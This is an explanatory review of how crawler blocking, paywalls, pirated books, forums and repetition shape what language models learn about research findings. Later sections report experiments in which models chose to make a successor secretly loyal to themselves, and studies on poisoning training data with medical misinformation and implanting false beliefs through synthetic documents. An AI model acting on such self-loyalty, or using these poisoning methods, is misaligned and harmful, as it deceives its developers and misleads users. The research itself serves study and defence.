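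Developers can still train on pages that a crawler collected before it was blocked, but those copies may lack later corrections. More than 20% of the tokens gathered before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from Common Crawl, came from pages that Common Crawl could no longer visit by August 2025. So far the damage to the overall supply looks limited. The share of FineWeb, the larger collection, that scored well for educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. However, the share of its tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in the first 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025. Blocking may explain part of that fall, though the study cannot separate its effect from that of other changes on the web.

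Open repositories exist to share research, but they have a different reason to block crawlers. Bots can request so many files that the servers slow down or crash. For *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, Shearer and Walk (2025) surveyed members of the Confederation of Open Access Repositories. More than 90% of the 66 repositories that replied had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. Repositories with problems may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. NISO's *AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes a separate survey of 43 museums, libraries and archives, in which 39 reported more traffic and 27 had identified AI bots as the cause.

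Kansa (2026), in *Archaeology in the AI Era*, explains why bot traffic threatens open access. Once someone has paid for research and publication, letting one more person read a paper online costs almost nothing. Heavy bot traffic raises the cost of providing each free copy and can crowd out human readers. Kansa runs the technology for Open Context, a nonprofit that publishes archaeological data, and spent about a week setting up defences against bots. The defences cut the processor load on its main server from 10–25% to about 5%.

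COAR (2025) warned that some institutions had used such defences to close their repositories to all machines, including the indexes that help people find papers. Its later guidance, described in Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots*, concludes that no single measure solves the problem. Repositories often hold the only free copy of an article that is paywalled on the journal's website. When a repository blocks crawlers, people can still read that copy, but a law-abiding developer may be left with only the abstract. This should mostly leave models ignorant rather than biased, unless the repositories that block crawlers hold different findings from the rest.

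### Does paywalled text get in anyway?

Paywalls and crawler rules matter less if developers get the text another way. Publishers have licensed some paywalled research to AI companies, and pirated libraries offer much more. One of these collections, Books3, contains about 196,000 books that a programmer took from a pirate site and packaged for training language models. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) reports that Meta used Books3 for its Llama models, but most developers have not said whether they used it.

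Jia and Nagaraj tested six models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. They took up to 100 short passages from each book, removed a name from each passage and asked the models to fill it in. The passages did not identify the book they came from, so a model had to know the text fairly well to fill in the name.

Popular books might be both more common in Books3 and easier to learn about elsewhere, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a book is in the collection but should not otherwise affect the test score. Books3 has many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018, apparently because of when the pirate site was most active. If models do better on books from well-covered years, access to the full text is a likely reason. They also checked that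 the result held after accounting for each book's reviews and ratings on Goodreads.

A book's inclusion in Books3 raised scores by a relative 23% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, or between 2 and 3 percentage points on scores of about 11 or 12%. Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models gained 7 to 9%. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, did not measurably improve. This adds to the doubts about using tiny models to choose sources, since a text's benefit may appear only in much larger models.

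The gains were larger for less popular books. A model can learn about a famous book from reviews, summaries and quotations, but it may need the full text to learn about an obscure one. The same probably applies to research. A model can learn about a famous trial from news stories even if the paper is paywalled, but a small null result that nobody discusses may be available only in the paper.

Part of the apparent effect of Books3 could come from other websites. A book from 2022 had less time than one from 2013 to attract online discussion before a model's training data ended, and review counts may not fully correct for that. The test also measures memory for names, which is very different from understanding a scientific argument.

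Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, studied paywalled text more directly, using 34 technology books from the publisher O'Reilly Media, which makes parts of each book free and sells access to the rest. They showed a model a real paragraph alongside three paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. A model should do better on books it trained on than on books published after its training data ended.

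GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the paywalled parts, which means that if someone picked one older and one newer book at random, the model would have a higher success rate on the older one 82% of the time. Chance is 0.5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller GPT-4o mini were close to it, at 0.54 and 0.56. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the free parts, but differences in writing style could explain why this was lower.

The sample was very small. Only five of the 24 books in the GPT-4o comparison were new enough to serve as unseen books, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. The researchers later found that two of those five might not have been entirely new to the model. GPT-4o also picked out the original paragraph 78% of the time for the newer books, so most of its success came from telling human writing from a paraphrase. Even if it did recognize some of the text, it may have seen it in passages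 that users pasted in or other websites quoted. O'Reilly also heads O'Reilly Media, and a foundation connected with the company paid for part of the study. The result makes it more likely that GPT-4o was trained on paywalled books, but doesn't prove it.

Lawsuits provide another kind of evidence. Rosenblat and colleagues cite a report by the technology site Ars Technica on a case against Meta, in which authors used the company's unsealed emails to argue that it had downloaded more than 81.7 terabytes of pirated books. A complaint against OpenAI by the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, uses less direct evidence. According to Jia and Nagaraj, it infers from the size of an undisclosed dataset that its books probably came from a pirate library.

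All of this evidence concerns books. The pirate library LibGen, which held every O'Reilly book in the test, also offers journal articles, so a developer that copied all of it would have obtained paywalled research too. But a developer could have downloaded the books without the articles, and neither experiment tested models on paywalled papers. Some leading models have plausibly been trained on large numbers of pirated articles, but the evidence is much weaker than for books.

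Developers could settle the question by disclosing their training data, but Droste and colleagues note that most release little more than a total number of tokens. This lack of disclosure also limits what researchers can infer from Olmo 3 about its larger competitors. Olmo 3's crawler did not bypass paywalls, so a gap in its knowledge of paywalled research might not exist in a model whose developer bought or pirated the same papers.

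## Forums, encyclopedias and other retellings of research

A training corpus can contain a well-known finding many times. The original paper may appear once, or only as an abstract, alongside press releases, news stories, a Wikipedia article, blog posts and forum threads. How often people retell a finding depends partly on how interesting they think it is, so retelling can skew the corpus toward interesting findings even if the papers are balanced.

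### Repetition and memory

The effect of repetition is easiest to study in novels, because researchers can count how often an exact passage appears online. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on passages from 571 works of fiction, using the missing-name test that Jia and Nagaraj later ran with Books3. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every name wrong. GPT-4 got 98% right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

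They then searched the web for ten-word strings from each book. For books published before 1928, which are out of copyright in the United States, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. For newer books it was 0.37. GPT-4 supplied 24% of the names in science fiction and fantasy novels but under 2% in a set of novels by Black authors.

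The web copies may not have caused the memory. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both, since a popular book is also more likely to be in collections that no search engine covers. They also found that GPT-4's wrong guesses were more often characters from books it had memorized well than from other books. A much-repeated scientific finding might similarly turn up in answers to related questions, but nobody has shown this with the same test.

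### How much forum text corpora contain

The best figures come from Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 89 billion tokens from Reddit (2.9% of the total), 70 billion from research papers (2.3%) and 4.3 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks (0.14%). Reddit's lead over papers is much larger when counted in documents, at 377 million to 38.8 million, because the average Reddit document has only about 240 tokens.

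Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has no separate entry in Dolma. It made up 5.1% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, and 2.0% of the training mix for Meta's first Llama model in 2023. These shares are minimums because ordinary web crawls also pick up forum pages.

Olmo 3's main training phase has no separate forum source, but its second phase includes Reddit content in the form of quiz questions. Ettinger and colleagues used about 101 million of these items, averaging 58 tokens each. The format may matter more than the amount, because a thread can contain an answer, an objection and someone's admission that the evidence is poor, while a multiple-choice question has one correct option.

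Forum users have also influenced which other pages developers collect. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. Olmo 3's quality filter was trained partly on Reddit answers.

Reddit now sells access to its text. In early 2024 the company told investors that it had signed licensing contracts of two to three years, worth $203 million in total. Reuters reported that one of them, with Google, was worth about $60 million a year. OpenAI announced its own agreement in May 2024 without giving a price. Both companies got access to Reddit's data interface, which supplies structured posts soon after people write them. A developer with such a licence may therefore have thousands of comments about a paywalled paper but only the abstract of the paper.

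### What journalists and other researchers pass on

Newspapers strongly favour positive findings, at least in medicine. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues (2017) checked the coverage of 4,723 studies of possible links between a disease and a risk factor, such as smoking or a gene. Newspapers covered 156 of these studies, but none of the null results from studies that were the first to test a link. Later meta-analyses confirmed only 49% of the findings that newspapers covered.

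Newspapers published 234 articles about 35 initial studies that later research contradicted, but only four articles reported a later null result and mentioned that it refuted the earlier claim. A crawler that collected all of these articles would have about 58 reporting a contradicted finding for every one correcting it.

Exaggeration often starts before a journalist is involved. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers and the resulting news stories. When a release gave readers more direct health advice than the paper did, 58% of the news stories also exaggerated the advice, compared with 17% when the release did not. The study was observational, so some of the difference may arise because certain studies invite exaggeration from both press officers and journalists.

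There is less evidence about social media. Haber and colleagues (2018) examined the 50 health studies that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015. Reviewers thought that 34% of the papers and 48% of the news articles about them used causal language that was too strong for the evidence. This shows that popular research often reaches the public in an overstated form. It does not show that sharing favours weak research, because there was no comparison group of rarely shared studies.

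Researchers are not much better at passing on failed replications. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology papers that a large project had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate lost only 5 to 9% of their citations relative to those that replicated, which could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it. Later papers therefore add more documents that state the original finding, usually without the correction.

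### Wikipedia and a second effect of access

Many of the volunteers who find and read sources for Wikipedia have no university library. In *Amplifying the impact of open access*, Teplitskiy, Lu and Duede (2017) studied leading journals in 26 fields and found that the odds of being cited in the English Wikipedia were 47% higher for open-access journals than for paywalled ones. In *Open access improves the dissemination of science*, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared individual articles and, after accounting for other differences, found that open ones were 15% more likely to be cited there. The advantage was largest for articles with few academic citations.

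Whether a paper is free to read therefore matters both when a crawler looks for it and when an editor chooses what to summarise. The effect through editors probably changes a claim's odds only slightly. Suppose that 60% of the papers supporting a claim and 40% of those against it are free to read, and that editors are 15% more likely to cite a free paper than a paywalled one. Relative to a paywalled paper, the average supporting paper is then 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.4 = 1.09 times as likely to be cited, and the average opposing paper 0.4 × 1.15 + 0.6 = 1.06 times. The selection ratio is about 1.03. If editors were 47% more likely to cite free papers, it would still be only 1.08, whereas the paywall itself gives a ratio of 1.5 in this example.

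Wikipedia may also correct some of the bias in which studies journalists choose to cover. Under its guideline for medical articles, editors should prefer reviews to single studies, which should keep out many first findings that later research contradicts. Wikipedia also influences journal papers. Thompson and Hanley (2018) commissioned new Wikipedia articles on chemistry, published a random half, and found that the wording of later journal papers moved towards that of the published articles.

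### AI risk as a test case

Much of the discussion of risks from advanced AI has taken place on free websites, including LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Posts on these sites do not go through a journal's peer review. People who think the danger is small have less reason to write there, so the posts may lean towards concern.

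It is hard to find out how much of this text a corpus contains. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of terms to filter out discussion of AI, and the filter flagged 9.3% of their main training data. That is far more than the true share of text about AI risk, because they deliberately made the filter too broad. It would remove a document containing both "robot" and "dangerous", for example, and it caught a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course.

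The forums themselves are much smaller. One public collection of LessWrong posts has about 43,000 entries, judging by its name. At a guessed average of 2,000 tokens per post, it would contain 86 million tokens, or about 0.003% of a corpus the size of Dolma. Comments, copies and quotations would add to this, but most of what a model learns about dangerous AI probably comes from news stories, films and fiction.

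Some evidence suggests that this wider discussion is lopsided. To test their filter, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents. They put 230 in a category that covers misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They describe naturally occurring examples of well-behaved AI as rare. But they had searched for documents using science fiction terms and in collections of AI safety writing, so the 529 were not a random sample of the web.

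### Changing the amount of discussion

Tice and colleagues then tested whether such text affects a model's behaviour. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, all trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. One model got the ordinary data and another got the filtered data. A third got the ordinary data plus invented documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The fourth got the same amount of invented documents about AI systems behaving well instead.

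The invented documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and stories. Each described a choice an AI faced, what it did and why it rejected the alternative. The researchers tested each model by telling it that it was an AI and giving it thousands of situations with two options. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The 2,671 "article" questions used the same scenarios as the invented documents, and each question had thousands of matching documents. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

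| Training data | Bad option chosen, article questions | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus good AI | 9% | 6% |

More text about bad AI had a small effect that did not extend beyond the scenarios in the documents, while text about good AI had a large effect on both sets of questions. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that good examples were scarce to begin with. To use invented numbers, suppose that 2% of a corpus describes bad AI and 0.1% describes good AI, a ratio of 20 to 1. Adding text about bad AI equal to 1% of the corpus raises the ratio to 30 to 1, while adding the same amount about good AI lowers it to about 1.8 to 1.

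The result for ordinary data is harder to interpret. The researchers showed the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50%, close to the 45% in the table. The model trained on ordinary data also had the strongest preference for one position, so some of its "misaligned" answers may come from misunderstanding the question. The filter also removed a lot of unrelated text. The researchers trained each version only once because every run cost about $35,000.

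The form of the text also seemed to matter. In a separate comparison, documents written for the test scenarios worked much better than stories with a kindly AI character, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. Much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. But the documents also resembled the test more closely than the stories did, so the comparison does not show that factual writing is more persuasive than fiction.

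### What later training leaves behind

Chatbots go through further training before release, which could erase these effects. Tice and colleagues trained every model on the same set of about 2 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They also tried adding the invented documents only at the very end of the first phase, in a tenth of the amount. The table gives the share of bad choices on the article questions. In both cases, the models were told that they were AIs.

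| Training data | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad AI, only at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good AI, only at the end | 1% | 14% |

The benefit of good examples mostly survived. The model that had seen bad examples throughout ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary data, possibly because a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when the bad examples came at the end, the harm persisted. The timing of a document can therefore matter more than its share of the corpus, so a small source used in a late training phase, such as Olmo 3's Reddit questions, is more important than its size suggests.

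After further training on programming and multiple-choice questions, the models made bad choices about as often as before. But when the researchers trained them on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of the models started to give broadly harmful answers, including the one that had learned from good examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a larger test that found weaker effects. OpenAI trained models similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same invented documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations, there was no consistent difference between the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad ones. In tests where the models acted as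 agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model that had seen no such documents. OpenAI used a smaller dose of the documents than the original experiment did and added them at only one stage, so the effects might have lasted longer with a different mix.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than the original corpus. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator.

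That argument is weaker for beliefs about research. Developers train directly for good behaviour, but they do not train a model on the right answer to every disputed scientific question. A mistaken belief about a supplement might therefore survive training that removes a tendency to deceive. These experiments can't show whether it would, because they measured which action a model chose, not whether it accepted a research finding. They do show that a modest amount of one-sided text can change a model's answers on closely related questions, and that the change may not extend much further.

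### Corrections and failed attempts

Forums and blogs also contain criticism that journals publish late or not at all. In December 2010, the journal *Science* published a paper about a bacterium that could apparently use arsenic in place of phosphorus. The microbiologist Rosie Redfield posted a detailed critique on a blog within days. *Science* published formal criticisms about six months later and did not retract the paper until 2025. During those first six months, a corpus without blogs would have contained the claim but very little of the criticism.

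People also use forums to ask why a method isn't working. Those who reply may blame a wrong setting or a contaminated chemical, or list things that others have tried without success. Such details would not normally appear in a paper, and these threads are some of the only public text about unsuccessful work that researchers never write up. Their quality is uneven, and voters may favor a confident reply over a correct one.

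Language models may be reducing the supply of public forum discussions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar forums whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. When someone asks a chatbot instead of a forum, there is no public thread for other people to correct.

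## How a model settles on a claim when its documents disagree

A model reads many documents about a much-discussed claim, and some of them contradict the others. The number of documents on each side strongly affects what the model ends up believing. The wording and the pattern of the errors also matter, while the identity of the source seems to matter less than one might hope. Most of the evidence comes from small models or invented facts, because researchers can rarely list everything a commercial model has read about a real claim.

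### From repetition to recall

Training makes a claim slightly more probable each time a document states it, and training on other text then undoes part of the increase. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues (2024) added invented facts to a model's training text and found that the probability of a fact rose each time the model trained on it and fell in between. It fell faster when the fact was repeated in exact copies than when it was paraphrased.

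A made-up example shows how forgetting can affect rare claims. Suppose each mention adds 1 point to a claim's strength, the strength halves every 1,000 training steps, and the model needs half a point to answer correctly. If documents mention the claim every 1,000 steps, its strength never falls below half a point. If they mention it every 10,000 steps, the model can recall it for only the first 1,000 steps after each mention, and almost no strength is left by the next one. Real forgetting slows down over time, so the real difference should be smaller. Still, if a positive finding is retold dozens of times and the null results only two or three times, a model could recall only the positive finding, even though both are in its corpus.

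Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer trivia questions better when more of their training documents mention the relevant terms. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, found the same pattern for abbreviations in doctors' notes. They estimated that about 111,000 documents in the Dolma corpus use "AFIB" to mean atrial fibrillation. But a term can be routine in a profession and still be almost absent from a model's training data. By their estimate, only one Dolma document uses "HKS" to mean the heel-knee-shin test, although the abbreviation occurs 6,457 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes.

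*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared the frequency of facts with a model's accuracy at ten points during training and found a roughly linear relationship that formed early. But a model may still answer a particular question correctly at one point in training and get it wrong later, according to *From Data to Knowledge* (2025).

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models recognised a fact more readily when the sentence went from a common name to a rare one than when the order was reversed. A model might therefore recognise that a well-known disease involves an obscure gene, but miss the same link when the sentence starts with the gene. When both names were common, the order made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant.

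Varied documents help a model apply what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents stating false facts, keeping the number of documents at 40,000 while changing how varied they were. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the fact to a related problem. Stating the false fact more clearly also strengthened the belief, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect. If this carries over to real research, blunt accounts of a finding by journalists, textbook writers and forum users, each in their own words, will influence a model more than the same number of copies of a cautious abstract.

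### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

The number of documents that mention a disputed claim is a poor measure of how many support it. *From Data to Knowledge* counts a fact as mentioned whenever its two terms occur in the same sentence, but a sentence containing "vaccines" and "autism" may assert a link or deny one. Jia and colleagues looked at 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, including the claimed link between vaccines and autism, and found that a meaningful share of the documents in real corpora supported them and that models sometimes repeated them.

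The cleanest evidence on how training handles such contradictions comes from Krestnikov's mathematical experiments. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, put 59% of the probability on the correct solution when the errors were random, but showed no preference for it when the errors followed a consistent false rule. If training counts as one more step with a selection ratio, the ratio was about 1.4 in favour of the truth for random errors and about 1 for systematic ones. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this corpus.

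*Truth as a Compression Artifact* takes its title from a possible explanation, though Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the experiments demonstrate it. Predicting text well is closely related to compressing it. A model can store the rules of arithmetic once and use them to predict every correct solution, but it has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule is as easy to store as a true one, so compression doesn't favour the true rule.

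The problem was the flaw described earlier in tests that use a single wrong answer. In one experiment, Krestnikov compared a corpus whose errors all came from one false rule with a corpus whose errors came from two. The correct solution's share of the total probability was almost the same in both cases, at 47.9% and 47.8%. But it beat a wrong solution in 47% of comparisons in the first case and 79% in the second, because each wrong answer had become easier to beat. That increase had looked like strong support for the compression theory. The same flaw exaggerates the main result. The model that put 59% of the probability on the correct solution had a success rate of 87% in the usual comparison with a single wrong answer.

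Later experiments with larger models suggest that predictability is the important factor. In the table, wrong answers are always as common as correct ones, and only the method of choosing the wrong answers changes. A share of about 50% means no preference.

| How the wrong answer was chosen | Share on the correct answer, 418 million parameters | Share on the correct answer, 3.08 billion parameters |
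|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models failed to learn | 56.1% | 54.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| By adding an amount that depends on one digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.7% |

The formula in the second row gives a consistent wrong answer to each problem, but the models could not learn it, so its errors were effectively random to them. They could learn the digit rule in the last row, and the correct answer's share fell below half. In a model of similar size, however, the correct answer was still more likely than the digit rule's answer, with 65% of the probability when only those two were compared. The rest of the lost probability went to other wrong answers, so the digit rule may mainly have lowered the models' confidence in the arithmetic.

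Even when random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the model favored the correct one more than its frequency would predict. With four random errors for every correct solution, copying the frequencies would put 20% on the correct one, and the model put 36% on it. For systematic errors, a smaller majority was enough to mislead the model. It preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

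Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using Wikipedia paragraphs with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text showed no preference for the original. The general pattern has one unexplained exception. When a false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in a problem, models favored the correct answer, which got about 56%.

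### Scattered errors and shared errors

A model that gives the most common answer in its documents, whether or not it is true, can still be right when most of the documents are wrong, as long as their mistakes differ. Suppose 40% of documents give the right dose of a drug and 60% give a wrong one. If the wrong documents are spread evenly over ten doses, each wrong dose appears in only 6% of documents, so the model gives the right dose. If the wrong documents all give the same dose, it appears in 60% of documents and the model gives that one instead.

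Many distortions in scientific publishing push results in the same direction, whereas typing errors and misread tables are usually scattered. Publication bias, selective reporting and spin mostly make treatments look better than they are. Disputed claims are also often yes-or-no questions, so the documents that get them wrong give the same wrong answer. Systematic bias may therefore be more likely to mislead a model than a much larger number of random mistakes.

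That is an inference from small models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. A biased literature is also less self-contained than a false rule of arithmetic. If a published result conflicts with well-established biology, a model has learned other things that count against it. Slocum and colleagues' results partly support this, because false facts that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant and easier to remove. But an inflated effect for a plausible treatment contradicts very little of what a model has learned elsewhere.

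### Do models weigh their sources?

A reader who finds two conflicting claims will usually ask who made them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to do something similar during training. They gave famous people random code names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, each stating that a code name stood for a particular person, and on questions and answers that used the code names. Definitions that began with one random tag always matched the answers, and definitions that began with another never did.

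The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but without questions and answers to check them against. The model learned more from definitions with the previously reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent, and generally larger in bigger models. On one test, however, the model learned even better from definitions with a tag it had never seen, and the researchers could not explain why.

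In principle, then, a model might learn more from journals than from anonymous posts. But in this experiment, a source is "reliable" if it helps predict other text in the corpus. If most documents repeat a mistaken finding, a source that also repeats it will count as more reliable than one that disputes it.

Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to mention well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and their models learned the false claims about equally well from each version. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the models' beliefs on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The result about names is compatible with the earlier one because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had many chances to check each tag against the answers, while nothing in Slocum and colleagues'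 documents showed whether a famous name deserved trust.

Models take sources into account when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

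Repetition overturned these preferences. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, the models switched to the user's version, whose probability rose by an average of 30 percentage points. Identical tables from two different users raised it by 34 points, but listing both users above a single table raised it by only 6. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of users it came from. Telling them to judge the credibility of the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Five news stories about one small trial could have a similar effect on a model that searches the web.

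The previous test made the models choose an answer without reasoning first, which probably made them look worse. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) included models that do reason. GPT-4o wrote the test's documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the styles of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one task, a model saw a reliable and an unreliable document that disagreed on a number. For example, an encyclopedia article might give an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story mentioned $9.5 billion.

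No model consistently chose the better source. Reasoning models came much closer than others. OpenAI's small o3-mini did better than Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which more often answered that it did not know. Most models did worse on pairs of real news articles, where the two articles were more alike in style.

Models did worse on a task that looks easier, in which they saw one untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant ones and were told to ignore unreliable sources and to answer "I don't know" if necessary. Every model repeated the untrustworthy information more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost every time. Yet all of them could correctly identify the better sources when asked. The newest models tested date from mid-2025, and since reasoning helped so much, current models may well do better. Still, these results are a reason to test whether a model acts on its judgment of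 a source, as well as whether it can state that judgment.

### Training on text marked as false

A corpus contains many documents that repeat a claim while warning that it is false, such as a retracted paper with a notice at the top. Slocum and colleagues tested an extreme case by starting every invented document with a sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Neither warning did much to stop the models from absorbing plausible claims, though warnings did weaken belief in outlandish ones, such as a false law of gravity.

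The models understood the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and identified the text as false. A likely reason the warnings failed is that training still rewards a model for predicting the rest of the document, which averaged about 500 tokens and argued for the claim throughout. The researchers found one way to prevent the belief completely. They trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, and it no longer gave the false answer once they removed those instructions.

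Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for a very different kind of belief in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained models on remarks that a person with a particular view of themselves might make, such as someone who feels incapable. The models then chose answers expressing that view more often, even on questions unlike those in their training. When the same remarks were presented as another person's thoughts or as examples on a therapy worksheet, the effect was still half to four-fifths as large.

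These results suggest that adding a retraction notice to a paper may do little to stop a model from learning the paper's conclusion. They are less relevant to articles that debunk a claim by stating the correct answer and giving reasons for it, because training on such articles makes the correct answer more probable. Apart from the warning, Slocum and colleagues' documents supported the false claim throughout.

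### How much text it takes

Very small amounts of misinformation can damage a model. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training corpus with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to make harmful medical errors. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens, roughly the length of 6,600 of its academic PDFs and about one-fortieth of what Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute.

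This experiment simulated a deliberate attack, but ordinary publishing could supply a similar amount of one-sided text on a popular subject. That text might not have the same effect, because a popular subject also has many accurate documents, whereas an attacker can pick topics that have few.

Slocum and colleagues found that a model typically came to believe a single false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and that outlandish claims needed more. They gave already finished models further training on equal amounts of invented documents and ordinary web text, so the false claims were far more concentrated than any claim in a natural corpus. The probability a model gave to the false answer beforehand was a good predictor of whether the Belief would take hold, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. A finding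 that few people have written about should therefore be easier to overturn than common knowledge.

A model may repeat a false claim without using it much. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. But in a game where they chose a card based on their knowledge of capitals, they made the false choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. For some facts, the models still stated the correct answer but shifted towards the false one in their choices.

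The same researchers trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson. The models still generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson even when they did not retain the inflated number. Misleading wording had this effect even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. Spin in scientific abstracts might have a similar effect. A model could learn that a treatment is promising without retaining the figures that show how little it did.

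### What later training and reasoning can correct

Developers can correct a specific error if they know about it. Slocum and colleagues usually replaced a true belief with a false one, but the same method should work in reverse. It also lasts better than an instruction. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models that got their facts from the prompt gave them up more easily in an argument than models that had learned them from thousands of documents. Finding the errors is difficult because developers can't check every claim in the scientific literature.

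Asking a model to think harder did little to correct false beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' tests. They implanted false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to question the reliability of its own knowledge, but up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. The model switched answers partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and on plausible subjects it switched from the true answer to the false one more often than the reverse. One model, reasoning about an implanted baking temperature of 450°F, correctly noted that 350°F is usually recommended but still settled on 450°F. Future models may be better at rejecting false claims if developers train them to question what they have learned.

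Reasoning might fail partly because a model can remember a conclusion without remembering how much evidence supports it. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but another toss should change the first estimate far more than the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure how firmly models hold their beliefs. They gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, followed by new ones, and calculated how many new tosses the models treated the old results as equal to. The correct answer is 64. The models treated a full list of the old tosses as equal to 20 to 53 new ones, and a summary of the totals as equal to 9 to 151. When the models first wrote out the totals in their reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 in both cases.

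The models in that experiment could reread the evidence in the prompt, but a model answering from memory may believe that a drug works without any reliable record of whether one small trial or forty large ones support it. Asking it to list the studies it remembers could help, although it may leave some out or invent others.

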